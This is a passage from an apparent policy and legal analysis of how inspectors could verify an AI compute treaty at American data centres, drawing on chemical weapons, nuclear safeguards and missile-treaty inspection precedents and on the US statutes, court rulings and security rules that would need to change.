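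Trial inspections suggest that the approach can work even at secret sites. Britain ran a series at its own government facilities, and *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented at a workshop. One was that a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Another was that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt that it was leading them. At least eight countries, including the United States, had held trials by then, but with teams of only about ten people, and a real inspection of a large site could need many more.

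The weakness of challenge inspections is that a country has to request one. No country did so in the convention's first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations during that time. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue that countries do not use formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. For a classified hall, an automatic trigger would need measurements that the host government had already agreed to release.

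Managed access also puts secrets at some risk. Before the convention took effect, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) warned Congress that inspection teams would include people from rival countries, both political adversaries and economic competitors, who might be tempted to collect other information. It concluded that inspections might add only slightly to industrial espionage, since spies had many other methods, and that companies could manage the threat with careful preparation. Defense contractors would have to weigh the cost of preparing against the fairly low chance that any one plant would face a challenge inspection.

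### Preparing American sites

The US government did much of that preparation itself. In 1990, the Department of Defense set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program to help defense facilities get ready for inspectors. Its members included the Department of Energy, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996). The program matters for an AI treaty because it already brings together agencies that would have to agree on what a foreign inspector may see.

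Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) runs the program and sends trained teams to military sites and contractors that ask for help. The National Security Agency advises on protecting information systems, and the Defense Intelligence Agency analyses what inspectors might learn. The part of the department that runs or funds a contract at a company's site is responsible for the program's actions there, and the program must coordinate its contacts with every other part that has a contract at the site. A shared cloud region could involve many parts of the department. The program can also help industrial sites outside defense, sometimes for a fee. A standards catalogue lists *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2018) as the active edition.

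The On-Site Inspection Agency's *Guide for Initial and Systematic Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) gives a more practical picture of inspections at declared chemical sites, mainly through questions for the site manager. An advance team experienced in treaties and escorting arrives within hours of the notification. The manager checks that the escorts know the limits on access, that the staff have rehearsed the opening briefing, and that the site has another way to answer the inspectors wherever it restricts what they see. After the visit, the manager asks whether the countermeasures worked, whether anyone revealed protected information, and what the inspection cost.

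Some of the guide's questions would worry an inspector. One is whether the inspectors' preliminary report reflects "what we want" them to carry away. Another is who should not speak to the inspectors, with a disgruntled employee given as a possible example. A host has legitimate reasons to choose who speaks, since an angry employee might reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty, but that employee might also be the most willing to report a violation. An AI treaty could let inspectors choose some of the people they interview, with a government official present to stop answers that would disclose classified information.

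### Requiring a company to show secrets

A US nuclear regulation goes further than managed access. *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (10 CFR 95.36) applies to companies that hold classified information in connection with a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Once the commission has authorized the disclosure in writing, the company "shall permit" an inspector with the right credentials to see classified information relevant to the inspection.

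The wording removes several of the obstacles that the Dutch engineer faced under the ordinary visit procedure. Under that procedure, a contractor could refuse a visitor, but a nuclear licensee cannot refuse an inspector once the authorization arrives. The regulation also defines relevance in advance, by citing another rule on what inspectors are entitled to check, so nobody at the company has to decide whether the inspector needs to know. If the authorization allows it, the company can give inspectors copies of classified documents marked for release to the IAEA, or send them to IAEA headquarters through the NRC. It must keep records of the visit for five years, including every document it released.

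Besides the IAEA, the rule covers representatives of any "other international organization" whose visits fall under an established agreement with the US government. A future AI inspectorate could qualify, but the rule would help it only at sites that hold secrets in connection with the NRC's work, and cloud providers generally do not. A drafter who wanted the same arrangement for data centres would need a similar rule from the agencies that oversee them.

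Even a faithful copy would leave large gaps. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* limits this part of the nuclear rules to Secret and Confidential information, because licensees may not receive Top Secret material. An authorization under section 95.36 also never covers Restricted Data. On the invented campus, the same terms would open the Army's Secret hall but not the intelligence agency's Top Secret hall or the nuclear laboratory's hall.

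This model gives up more secrecy than the others because an international organization receives classified information and the United States then depends on that organization to protect it. In return, inspectors can check a claim against the document itself instead of inferring the answer from what the host leaves uncovered. It is harder to judge how well this works in practice. The NRC's *Draft OMB Supporting Statement*, which estimates the paperwork the rules create, counts only four licensees that possess classified information and puts the time they would spend each year on records of IAEA visits at zero. Negotiators can cite the rule as proof that American law can require such access, but they would be wrong to present it as a busy inspection system.

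### Inspecting a plant with secret machines

Commercial enrichment plants show how inspectors can work around machines they are not allowed to examine. These plants use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the kind of uranium power stations need. The same machines can make uranium for bombs, so governments guard their design. In the United States, Restricted Data includes information about producing "special nuclear material", which includes enriched uranium. Centrifuge designs are therefore Restricted Data unless the government has declassified them, and the written authorization that gives the IAEA access to other secrets does not cover these designs.

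Inspectors get most of their evidence from the uranium. It arrives as a compound in steel cylinders, passes through linked groups of centrifuges called cascades, and leaves in other cylinders as enriched product or as waste. Inspectors weigh the cylinders, measure how enriched the contents are, and take samples for lab analysis. They compare what went in with what came out and what remains in the plant. If the figures differ by more than measurement error can explain, some uranium may have gone missing.

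This accounting could miss a plant that secretly rearranged its cascades to make bomb-grade uranium from undeclared material. To check for this, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which the IAEA and Euratom worked with countries developing centrifuge plants, agreed in 1983 that inspectors would make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls each year. The operator would have to let them in within about two hours. Inspectors follow agreed routes and look for changes to the pipework that could allow higher enrichment. The casings stay closed, so inspectors see the centrifuges without learning how the rotors inside work. They also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles of highly enriched uranium can show that a plant supposed to make only reactor fuel has enriched uranium further.

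The operator keeps its design secret and the inspectors still get strong evidence, but this requires very frequent measurement. It works because uranium is a physical material that has to enter and leave the plant, and enriching it further leaves traces.

### Watching the gate

A treaty can also keep inspectors out of the building. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's missile plants, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, a private defense contractor's factory. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987, according to a treaty history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

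The first 22 inspectors arrived in July 1988. Their hosts showed them the perimeter fence, exits and main gate, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. From then on, they patrolled the fence and watched the traffic leaving. They inspected any vehicle that carried a missile stage, or cargo that the plant declared to be over 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, FAS explains. American escorts were always present and confirmed the measurements. The inspectors also had closed-circuit television, gate switches and a small data centre of their own. They were never allowed inside the plant, Deseret News' *Work done* (2001) reported as the last of them prepared to leave after 13 years.

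The main risk to secrecy came from Soviet officials living nearby. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted in 1988 that they would be trained intelligence agents, and he worried about other defense companies within the 31-mile radius where they could travel. The United States relaxed the travel rules over the years. The cost was modest for a permanent inspection. Housing for the 30 inspectors cost $1.6 million, according to FAS, and the treaty required the inspecting side to pay for it.

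However, Magna was unusually easy to monitor. Production of Pershing motors had stopped there in June 1987, before the treaty took effect, and the United States offered the plant for the sake of reciprocity. The American inspectors at Votkinsk in Russia had a harder job, because the factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still producing the permitted SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside a closed railcar. The Americans needed an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the missile's second stage, and its installation and first use caused a serious dispute between the two governments in 1990. Inspectors need some way to see inside the container when permitted and prohibited products look the same from outside.

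### Counting warheads under covers

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, let inspectors get much closer to the warheads but still kept them hidden. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors at a missile base could choose a missile, and the host would open its front section with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

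The hard part is making sure that a cover does not hide an extra warhead. Draft rules in a leaked State Department cable (2009) would have let inspectors measure the covers before the host put them on, then look for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. The final terms may have differed. The earlier START treaty had needed extra rules for the covers on Russia's SS-25. A Department of Defense document gives the agreed length of the assembled cover as 229 centimetres and describes additional measurements and seals. Escorts also had to satisfy inspectors that any object they declared not to be a warhead was not one.

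New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* also required each country to put a unique identifier on every missile and heavy bomber. The host used its own technology and chose the identifier's size, and inspectors could read it from a spot that an escort chose. This let them match each missile or bomber to the declared list without touching it.

The United States and Russia made eighteen inspection visits a year before the pandemic, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*. They paused inspections when it began, and Russia later refused to restart them. Without inspections, the State Department could not confirm for three years running that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. American intelligence could still detect large changes, and a 2024 assessment found that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for part of the year. But satellites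 could not replace a person counting covered objects at close range.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. FAS's *The Aftermath* (2026) considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory any time soon, unless relations change significantly. Even if a treaty sets the right amount of access, inspectors can lose all of it when one side stops cooperating. An AI treaty should therefore state what each side may do if inspections stop, and how soon.

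### Comparing the models

| Model | Legal device | What inspectors see | Cost to secrecy | Cost to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A clause that lets the host keep inspectors out, as in the US agreements with the IAEA | Nothing in the excluded place, and perhaps no sign that it exists | Almost none | Very high if the treaty limits activities that could go on there |
| Managed access | A duty to admit inspectors, with a right to cover or restrict and a duty to offer other evidence | Rooms and equipment with secrets hidden, or a sample of buildings | Moderate, and dependent on preparation | Moderate, and higher for small violations |
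| Authorized access | A regulation that obliges the company to disclose once the government approves | Specified classified information, but no Restricted Data | High, because another organization holds the secret | Low for facts the authorization covers, but total for those it leaves out |
| Watching the boundary | A right to monitor exits, or to count objects under covers | Large cargo leaving a plant, or the number and outline of hidden objects | Low inside the boundary, with some risk from inspectors nearby | Low for large, distinctive objects, high for anything small or ambiguous |

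A treaty can use different models in different places. The Defense Department already combines two when it tries managed access before exclusion. Negotiators could allow exclusion only for halls below a certain size and require the host to accept monitoring at the boundary of each excluded hall. They could reserve authorized access for a few facts, such as a hall's chip count, and use managed access for the rest of the building. Each facility agreement could name the model that applies to each room.

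The choice also depends on who the inspectors work for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that the parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. The United States could more easily authorize classified disclosures to an institution with vetted staff than to a rival government. If Chinese officials are to inspect directly, boundary monitoring has the best record, since Soviet inspectors monitored an American missile plant from outside for years without a right to enter it.

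### Where the analogy with computers fails

Earlier inspectors mostly looked for objects or substances that a trained person or an instrument can recognize, such as a warhead, a rocket motor or a nerve agent. An AI chip is also a recognizable object, but the same chip can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. An inspector who has counted every chip in a hall may still not know whether the hall complies with the treaty.

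This causes a serious problem for managed access. The chemical rules let the host log off its computers and turn off anything that displays data. The IAEA protocol allows much the same in the United States, according to the Department of the Navy. At a chemical plant, these steps usually hide little of the evidence, because most of it is in tanks, pipes and waste. In a data hall, they protect the host's secrets but also hide the computers' activity, which is what the inspectors came to check.

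The chemical rules on samples offer a better precedent. A host can insist that the analysis report only whether particular chemicals are present, which gives inspectors the information the treaty calls for and keeps the rest of the plant's chemistry private. An equivalent for AI would be an instrument that examined a data hall's activity and reported only whether prohibited training had taken place there. No such instrument is ready yet. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that finding a way to inspect chips without exposing private data is one of the two preparations that AI verification most needs. Baker expects that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame.

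Delay also harms an inspection more at a data centre than at a chemical plant. Chemicals can leave residues that survive a hurried clean-up, but an operator can stop a computing job at once and delete the records. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, a host can wait about five days between learning which site inspectors want to see and letting them in, which is long enough to move files and prepare an innocent explanation. An AI treaty would need either much faster access or records that the operator cannot alter, such as sealed logs already running before anyone requests an inspection.

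Monitoring the exits is harder too. At Magna, inspectors could ignore small cargo because a missile stage cannot fit in a car. A trained AI model is a file, which can leave over a network cable or on a drive in someone's pocket. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, people and personal passenger vehicles leaving a site are exempt from inspection, so a treaty that copied its exit rules would miss the drive. The model may also never leave, since its owner can run it in the hall where it was trained. A record of network traffic might reveal large transfers, but it would not stop someone from using a prohibited model on site.

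Enrichment plants look like a closer match, because inspectors could try to account for chip-hours much as they account for uranium. To balance the account in the same way, they would need an independent measurement of what the chips did, because a record of past computing usually comes from the operator's own machines. Inspectors can weigh uranium themselves.

The older methods work much better for rules about hardware. Inspectors can count chips, read identifiers and seal a room, and New START showed that they can count objects under covers. Negotiators could therefore limit how many chips a classified hall may contain instead of what the chips may do. Inspectors would then only need to count the chips, and the host could keep the screens off. The limit would have to be low because, on the assumptions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, even 100 H100-equivalents could finish a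 prohibited training run in about four months. A cap of that size would slow a violation enough for other evidence to emerge, but could not prevent one.

A cap would also do nothing about undeclared halls. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but an earlier IAEA system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. Any exclusion in an AI treaty makes violations harder to identify, because an unexplained data centre in a satellite image could be either a violation or a lawful classified site. The treaty could reduce this confusion by asking each country to tell the inspectorate confidentially where its excluded halls are, if the government could authorize that disclosure.

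Access rules for AI would also age faster than those for chemicals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A treaty that listed permitted instruments or chip types in its main text could be out of date before every member had ratified it. Under the missile treaty, inspectors began work at Magna in July 1988, and in December 1989 the two governments signed a detailed memorandum that revised the equipment and procedures based on experience. An AI treaty could likewise establish the basic right of access in its main text and leave the details to an annex that the parties can amend without ratifying the whole agreement again.

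## Changing US law so that inspections are lawful

Even if a president signed a treaty promising foreign inspectors access to American data centres, a cloud provider could still lawfully keep them out. The treaty would bind the United States towards other countries, but its effect on what companies, judges and security officers must do at home would depend on its wording and on Congress. Congress has passed two statutes to let international inspectors into private sites, one for chemical weapons and one for nuclear safeguards, and an AI statute could reuse much of both.

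### Why signing a treaty is not enough

The Senate has to consent to a treaty by a two-thirds vote before the president can ratify it. Even then, US courts enforce it directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it operates as domestic law without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not domestic law in Texas, even though the United States had agreed by treaty to comply with that court's judgments. It also held that President George W. Bush could not make the judgment domestic law by ordering state courts to comply. An AI treaty under which each party "shall ensure" access for inspectors would probably not be self-executing either, because that wording leaves each government to choose how to provide access.

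Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty, but lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime or spend public money without a statute. A treaty also cannot override the Constitution, as four justices explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

A self-executing treaty and a federal statute have equal rank, so if they conflict, the later one prevails in US courts. In December 2025 Congress required a ban on Chinese access to the Defense Department's cloud systems. A later self-executing treaty could displace that ban, but the next annual defense law could restore it. The United States would then be violating the treaty even though its officials were following domestic law. If the treaty were not self-executing, the ban would stay in force. Judges try to read statutes consistently with treaties, but they cannot do so when a statute's wording clearly conflicts with the treaty.

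The president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate. Such an agreement can commit agencies to use discretion they already have, for example to approve visits by allied inspectors, but it cannot permit what a statute forbids. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also requires a treaty or legislation for any commitment that would limit American armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner". No court has decided whether a cap on military AI chips would count as such a limit, but an administration that relied on an executive agreement alone should expect opponents to argue that it does. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did for the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles. That avoids the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties, and the same bill can make the changes to domestic law.

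The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but for almost 18 months it had no statute to compel the inspections of private plants that the treaty required. The Senate was already working on the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* at ratification, but Congress later tied a version of the bill to sanctions over missile technology for Iran, and President Clinton vetoed it. The final version passed in October 1998 as part of a huge spending law. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a first chip register within 120 days, so the statute should come before ratification. Congress followed that order for the IAEA's Additional Protocol, passing the statute in 2006, before the protocol took effect in 2009.

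### The chemical weapons statute as a template

The 1998 statute gives OPCW inspectors a conditional right to inspect. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* makes the State Department the national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and coordinates the other departments. No inspection can go ahead without the State Department's authorization. Clinton divided the remaining work by executive order in June 1999 and made the Commerce Department responsible for obtaining warrants for the companies it regulates.

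An AI statute could follow the same division, with the State Department dealing with the inspectorate and Commerce handling commercial halls. The chemical statute names the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and the attorney general as members of the coordinating group, and lets the president choose the other members. An AI version should add the Director of National Intelligence, who would otherwise have no guaranteed say over halls like Hall C of the invented campus.

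The most useful clause for data centres concerns facility agreements. The U.S. Code's *Inspections* requires each agreement to list the "areas, equipment, computers, records, data, and samples" that are open to inspection, and those that are closed. The agreement also sets out how the owner will be notified and how long inspections may take. An agreement for a data hall could open the racks and the power meter to inspectors but close the drives, screens and network traffic. The company may help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them. For some chemical plants, the government makes an agreement only if the company asks for one. Every classified hall should have one, so that disputes over secret material are settled before inspectors arrive.

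For a routine inspection, the government must send the owner and the operator written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. The notice names the inspectors and explains why they chose the site. For a challenge inspection, the government decides when to send the notice, which must include the evidence the accusing country supplied. The statute does not require the government to notify a plant's customers. In a cloud hall the customers own the secrets, so an AI statute should also require notice to every government customer and to the cognizant security agency.

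An FBI special agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, presumably to keep treaty visits from becoming searches for ordinary violations. Cloud companies might ask for a similar ban on privacy and competition regulators. The FBI agent has no automatic right to enter a classified enclave, so the bureau would need agents whom the enclave's customers had approved in advance.

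The president can object to individual inspectors where the treaty allows it. Under the statute, the president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has been involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony under US law, or would endanger national security or the economy. No court can review the objection. This can quickly keep out a suspected spy, but a president could also use it to reject every inspector from one country. An AI treaty could limit the number of objections or let the inspectorate send a replacement within a few days.

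Under the statute, inspectors may examine anything on the premises that relates to compliance, including records and processes. They may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the treaty requires it. In a data centre, the exclusion for research data could cover most of the evidence, because the log of a training run is arguably a research record. The treaty should therefore name the logs that inspectors need. The statute also requires samples to stay in the country. If that rule were applied to AI, inspectors would have to analyse copied logs on American soil, which is inconvenient but still allows a real check.

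The Defense Department may help sites prepare for inspection, but one clause covers only private sites that the government neither owns nor contracts to use, which would exclude a classified cloud hall. The U.S. Code's *Assistance for facilities subject to inspection under Chemical Weapons Convention* is broader. It covers the owner or operator of any site facing inspection, as long as somebody reimburses the department.

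### Consent, warrants and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. The chemical statute therefore requires the government to ask permission first. The owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government must get a warrant. A facility agreement cannot take away this right to refuse. Once an inspection is properly authorized, wilfully obstructing it is illegal.

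For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected workplace safety inspections without a warrant, but accepted that a judge could issue one without suspicion if officials had chosen the business under a neutral plan. Under the chemical statute, an official swears that the treaty is in force, that it covers the plant, and that the OPCW chose the plant by the agreed procedures. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly.

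The official must also show that the inspection stays within certain limits. Plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals face at most one routine inspection a year, and the lowest-risk groups also have a national limit of 20. Congress should not copy these numbers for AI. Under a limit of one inspection a year, an inspectorate that updated its chip register every 90 days could check a given hall against only one of the year's updates.

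If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. To get one, it has to show probable cause, meaning specific evidence that makes a violation likely, and describe exactly what it wants to search. A country that suspects a hidden training run may have learned of it from a spy or an intercepted message, and may not want to show that evidence to an American judge. If the judge refuses the warrant, the inspectors cannot enter, and the United States has to explain why to the other parties to the treaty.

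The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose might reduce the problem. If Congress wrote a trigger into the statute, such as a gap of a specified size between a data hall's declared and measured power use, a judge could treat it as part of a neutral plan and issue an administrative warrant. No court has ruled on such a scheme.

Congress could try to avoid the need for warrants by declaring data centres a closely regulated industry. The Supreme Court lets officials inspect a few such businesses without a warrant, including gun dealers, mines and junkyards. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it declined to add hotels to the list, and cloud computing has an even shorter history of regulation. The Court also held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest records before facing a penalty. A law that required cloud providers to open their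 logs on demand would probably have to give them a similar chance.

Cloud computing also complicates consent. A chemical company usually owns both the plant and what is in it, but in Hall B the provider owns the building while the Army and two contractors control the information. The chemical statute has no rule for cases where the owner consents and an occupant refuses. An AI statute could let the provider consent to entry but require separate authority for anything that belongs to a customer. The Stored Communications Act already restricts public cloud providers from disclosing the contents of what their customers store, though inspectors could count chips without seeing those contents.

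The government might prefer to make consent to inspections a condition of its cloud contracts. The chemical statute bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right for the chemical treaty's purposes as a condition of a federal contract. If Congress copied that clause for AI, the government would lose the easiest way to get consent from the companies that matter most.

### Compensation for secrets and space

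The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the US government might have to compensate the owner if an inspector leaked one.

Under the chemical weapons statute, a company can sue the United States if an inspector exposes its confidential information. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects governments from being sued. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. In court, the company must first produce evidence that an inspector's actions exposed its information without authorization, and the government must then disprove the claim. If the government loses, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions, as does any foreign company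 that knowingly encouraged the leak. A foreign government that did so faces at least five years, although the president can waive this on national security grounds.

The amounts could be much larger for AI, because the weights of a leading model are worth far more than most chemical recipes. A developer might also find it hard to prove that an inspector leaked the weights when hackers were trying to steal them too. The simplest protection is never to give inspectors the weights. Congress should also update the statute's definition of confidential business information, which lists chemical structures and plant designs, to include model weights, source code and training methods.

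If the government forced a provider to keep a camera or traffic recorder in the hall, it might also have to compensate the provider, though probably not much for the space itself. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a cable company's small permanent installation on an apartment building was a taking, which requires compensation.

Resident inspectors could cause a larger dispute. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking of property. The Court distinguished this access from reasonable government searches and from inspections that are a condition of a licence or permit. A treaty that put inspectors in a data hall every day would be easier to defend against a takings claim if Congress made their access a condition of a licence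 to run large AI clusters.

### The president's veto

The U.S. statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection on American soil that the president judges could threaten national security. This clause may weaken inspections more than any other. It covers both routine and challenge inspections, at commercial plants as well as military bases.

Specialists in chemical disarmament, including Jonathan Tucker and Amy Smithson, criticized the veto soon after Congress passed it. The treaty gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who used the veto would break the treaty while following US law. The treaty already guards against abusive requests by letting three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop an inspection. Other governments could also pass similar clauses and cite the American one as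 a precedent.

Supporters of the clause can reply that the Senate might never have accepted the treaty without a last-resort power to refuse inspections. They can also point out that the clause requires the president to act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but this condition is weak because the statute provides no way to enforce it.

Deleting the clause would change less than the critics might hope. Every inspection needs the national authority's approval, and only the government can ask for a warrant. A president could stop an inspection by telling officials not to approve it or seek a warrant. For a classified enclave, the president could also withhold the disclosure authorization. A treaty should therefore assume that any government can block a visit, and set consequences for doing so.

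An AI statute could at least make denials of access visible. It could require the president to sign each denial personally, limit it to one data hall for 30 days, notify Congress and the inspectorate, and offer other evidence in the meantime. The treaty could provide that a second denial for the same hall within a year releases the other parties from some of their duties. Senators who wanted an unconditional veto would object, but the president could still protect a real secret.

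### How the nuclear statute differs

The statute for the Additional Protocol came eight years later and changed several of these choices. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls the inspectors' visits "complementary access".

| Subject | Chemical statute (1998) | Nuclear statute (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | State Department | Agencies that the president chooses |
| Warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative for routine visits, probable cause for challenges | Administrative for all visits, based on specific evidence or a neutral plan |
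| Very short notice | No special rule | Entry without consent or a warrant when the protocol gives two hours or less, if the Fourth Amendment allows it |
| Escort | FBI special agent | US government personnel at all times |
| Barred inspectors | Anyone to whom the president objects under the treaty | Nationals of countries on the US terrorism list |
| Protection of secrets | President may deny any inspection | Statute excludes sites and information of direct national security significance |
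| Congress | Annual report after inspections | List of sites 60 days before each declaration or revision |

The nuclear approach to warrants suits AI better, because an inspectorate with good reason to suspect a site would not need a criminal search warrant. The rule on very short notice also suits AI, because an operator can stop a computing job in seconds. But Congress allowed such entry only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits, which leaves the courts to decide the hard question of when it is lawful.

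Obstructing a visit can carry a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. That would hardly worry a large cloud company, though the threat of up to five years in prison would worry its executives more. The government can also ask a court to order access.

Congress must receive any change to the list of sites declared to the IAEA 60 days before the IAEA does. This rule would not work for AI. If a treaty required updates every 90 days, two-thirds of each period would pass before the inspectorate could learn about a new data centre. A classified notice to the relevant committees on the day the inspectorate receives the update would still keep Congress informed.

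The nuclear statute is of limited help with classified enclaves because it states that nothing in it permits anyone to disclose classified information or Restricted Data to the IAEA. On a plain reading, this clause does not affect permissions granted elsewhere, including the nuclear regulation that can require companies to show inspectors some secrets. But an AI statute with the same clause would not by itself give inspectors access to any classified enclave. Congress would have to add a sentence letting the president authorize the release of specified facts, such as the number of chips in a hall.

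The statute's rules on environmental sampling show how reluctant Congress can be. Inspectors may take samples in the United States only if the president reports that this is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to find secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Setting a good example does not count as a reason. An equally reluctant Congress might accept monitoring devices in American data halls only if they helped to catch cheating elsewhere. That condition would be unworkable for a treaty that also limited American computing.

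### The amendments an AI inspection needs

The table lists the smallest change that would remove each barrier. The difficulty ratings are judgements about politics as much as law. "Executive branch" means the president could make the change without a vote in Congress.

| Barrier | Instrument | Who can change it | Smallest sufficient change | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company can refuse entry | New implementing statute | Congress | Right to inspect listed data centres with consent or an administrative warrant, and compensation for losses | High |
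| A cleared contractor may not show secrets to inspectors | Industrial security rules, 32 CFR Part 117 | Executive branch: Defense Department with the other cognizant security agencies | Clause requiring access once the responsible agency authorizes it in writing | Moderate |
| Nobody has approved release of military information | National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1) | Executive branch: interagency committee, or the secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Standing decision to release named facts to a named inspectorate | Moderate for allies, extreme for China |
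| Intelligence rules on rooms, systems and releases | Directives 705, 503 and 403 | Executive branch: Director of National Intelligence | Order treating treaty inspections as a mission need, with one joint procedure | High |
| Export controls on commercial technology | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Executive branch: Commerce Department | New paragraph in License Exception GOV, and a matching change to its limits on AI chips | Low to moderate |
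| Export controls on military technical data | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Executive branch: State Department, plus a presidential report to Congress for China | Exemption for unclassified data that inspectors see during an authorized visit | Moderate for allies, very high for China |
| Ban on access to Defense Department clouds from four countries | Section 1692 of the defense law for fiscal 2026 | Congress | Exception for escorted physical inspections under a treaty in force | Very high |
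| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | Congress, though the Energy Department can declassify particular facts | No change if the data stay hidden, otherwise permission to disclose named facts | Very high for an amendment |
| A provider may breach its contracts | Government and commercial cloud contracts | Contracting agencies, providers and their customers | Term stating that an authorized inspection is not a breach | Low for new contracts, moderate for old ones |

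The clause in Part 117 could be short. It might require the contractor to let a named inspector acting under an international agreement see the listed information once the agency with jurisdiction authorizes disclosure in writing. A second sentence could let the contractor tell the inspector what limits apply, which the current rules forbid.

Under this amendment, the executive branch could probably oblige a provider to admit inspectors to Hall B, the classified hall, but not to Hall A, the ordinary commercial hall. Cleared contractors accept the industrial security rules as a condition of classified work, including government reviews of every area they control. An AI statute that copied the ban on waiving rights through contracts might remove this power over Hall B. The industrial security rules don't cover Hall A, so the president would need the provider's consent or a statute from Congress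 to inspect it.

For Restricted Data, it would be better to avoid amending the Atomic Energy Act. The number of chips in a hall is probably not Restricted Data, although it may be classified on other grounds. If the Energy Department confirmed in writing that the number is not Restricted Data, and kept the drives and screens covered, inspectors could count the chips without Congress amending the act. If a treaty required inspectors to learn what the chips had computed, this approach would not avoid an amendment.

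The ban on access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea is hard to get around. The Defense Department could interpret "access" narrowly, so that walking past covered racks did not count as access. But Congress asked for annual briefings on the subject and could override an interpretation it disliked. A treaty with Chinese inspectors would need at least an exception for escorted visits with no connection to any system.

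### Protecting the provider

A cloud provider that admits inspectors could face claims from customers who were promised confidentiality and never agreed to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act lets companies recover their own losses from the government, but its liability section does not protect them from their customers' claims. An AI statute should make good-faith compliance with an authorized inspection a defence to such claims.

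Government contracts can deal with this sooner. A contracting officer and the provider could agree that an authorized inspection is not a breach, that the agency pays for shielding equipment and lost computing time, and that a disclosure within the authorization does not count against the provider's facility clearance. The cognizant security agency would have to confirm the last point, since the contracting officer does not control the clearance. In a shared region like the AWS Secret Cloud, every customer's contract would need these terms, or one customer could still object.

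Commercial contracts often allow disclosures that the law requires. A provider that receives a warrant can probably rely on such a term, but one that lets inspectors in voluntarily may not be able to. Some companies might therefore refuse consent until they receive a warrant, even if they have no objection to the inspection. Officials planning an inspection should allow time to obtain a warrant and should not treat a first refusal as hostility.

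### What the president could do without Congress

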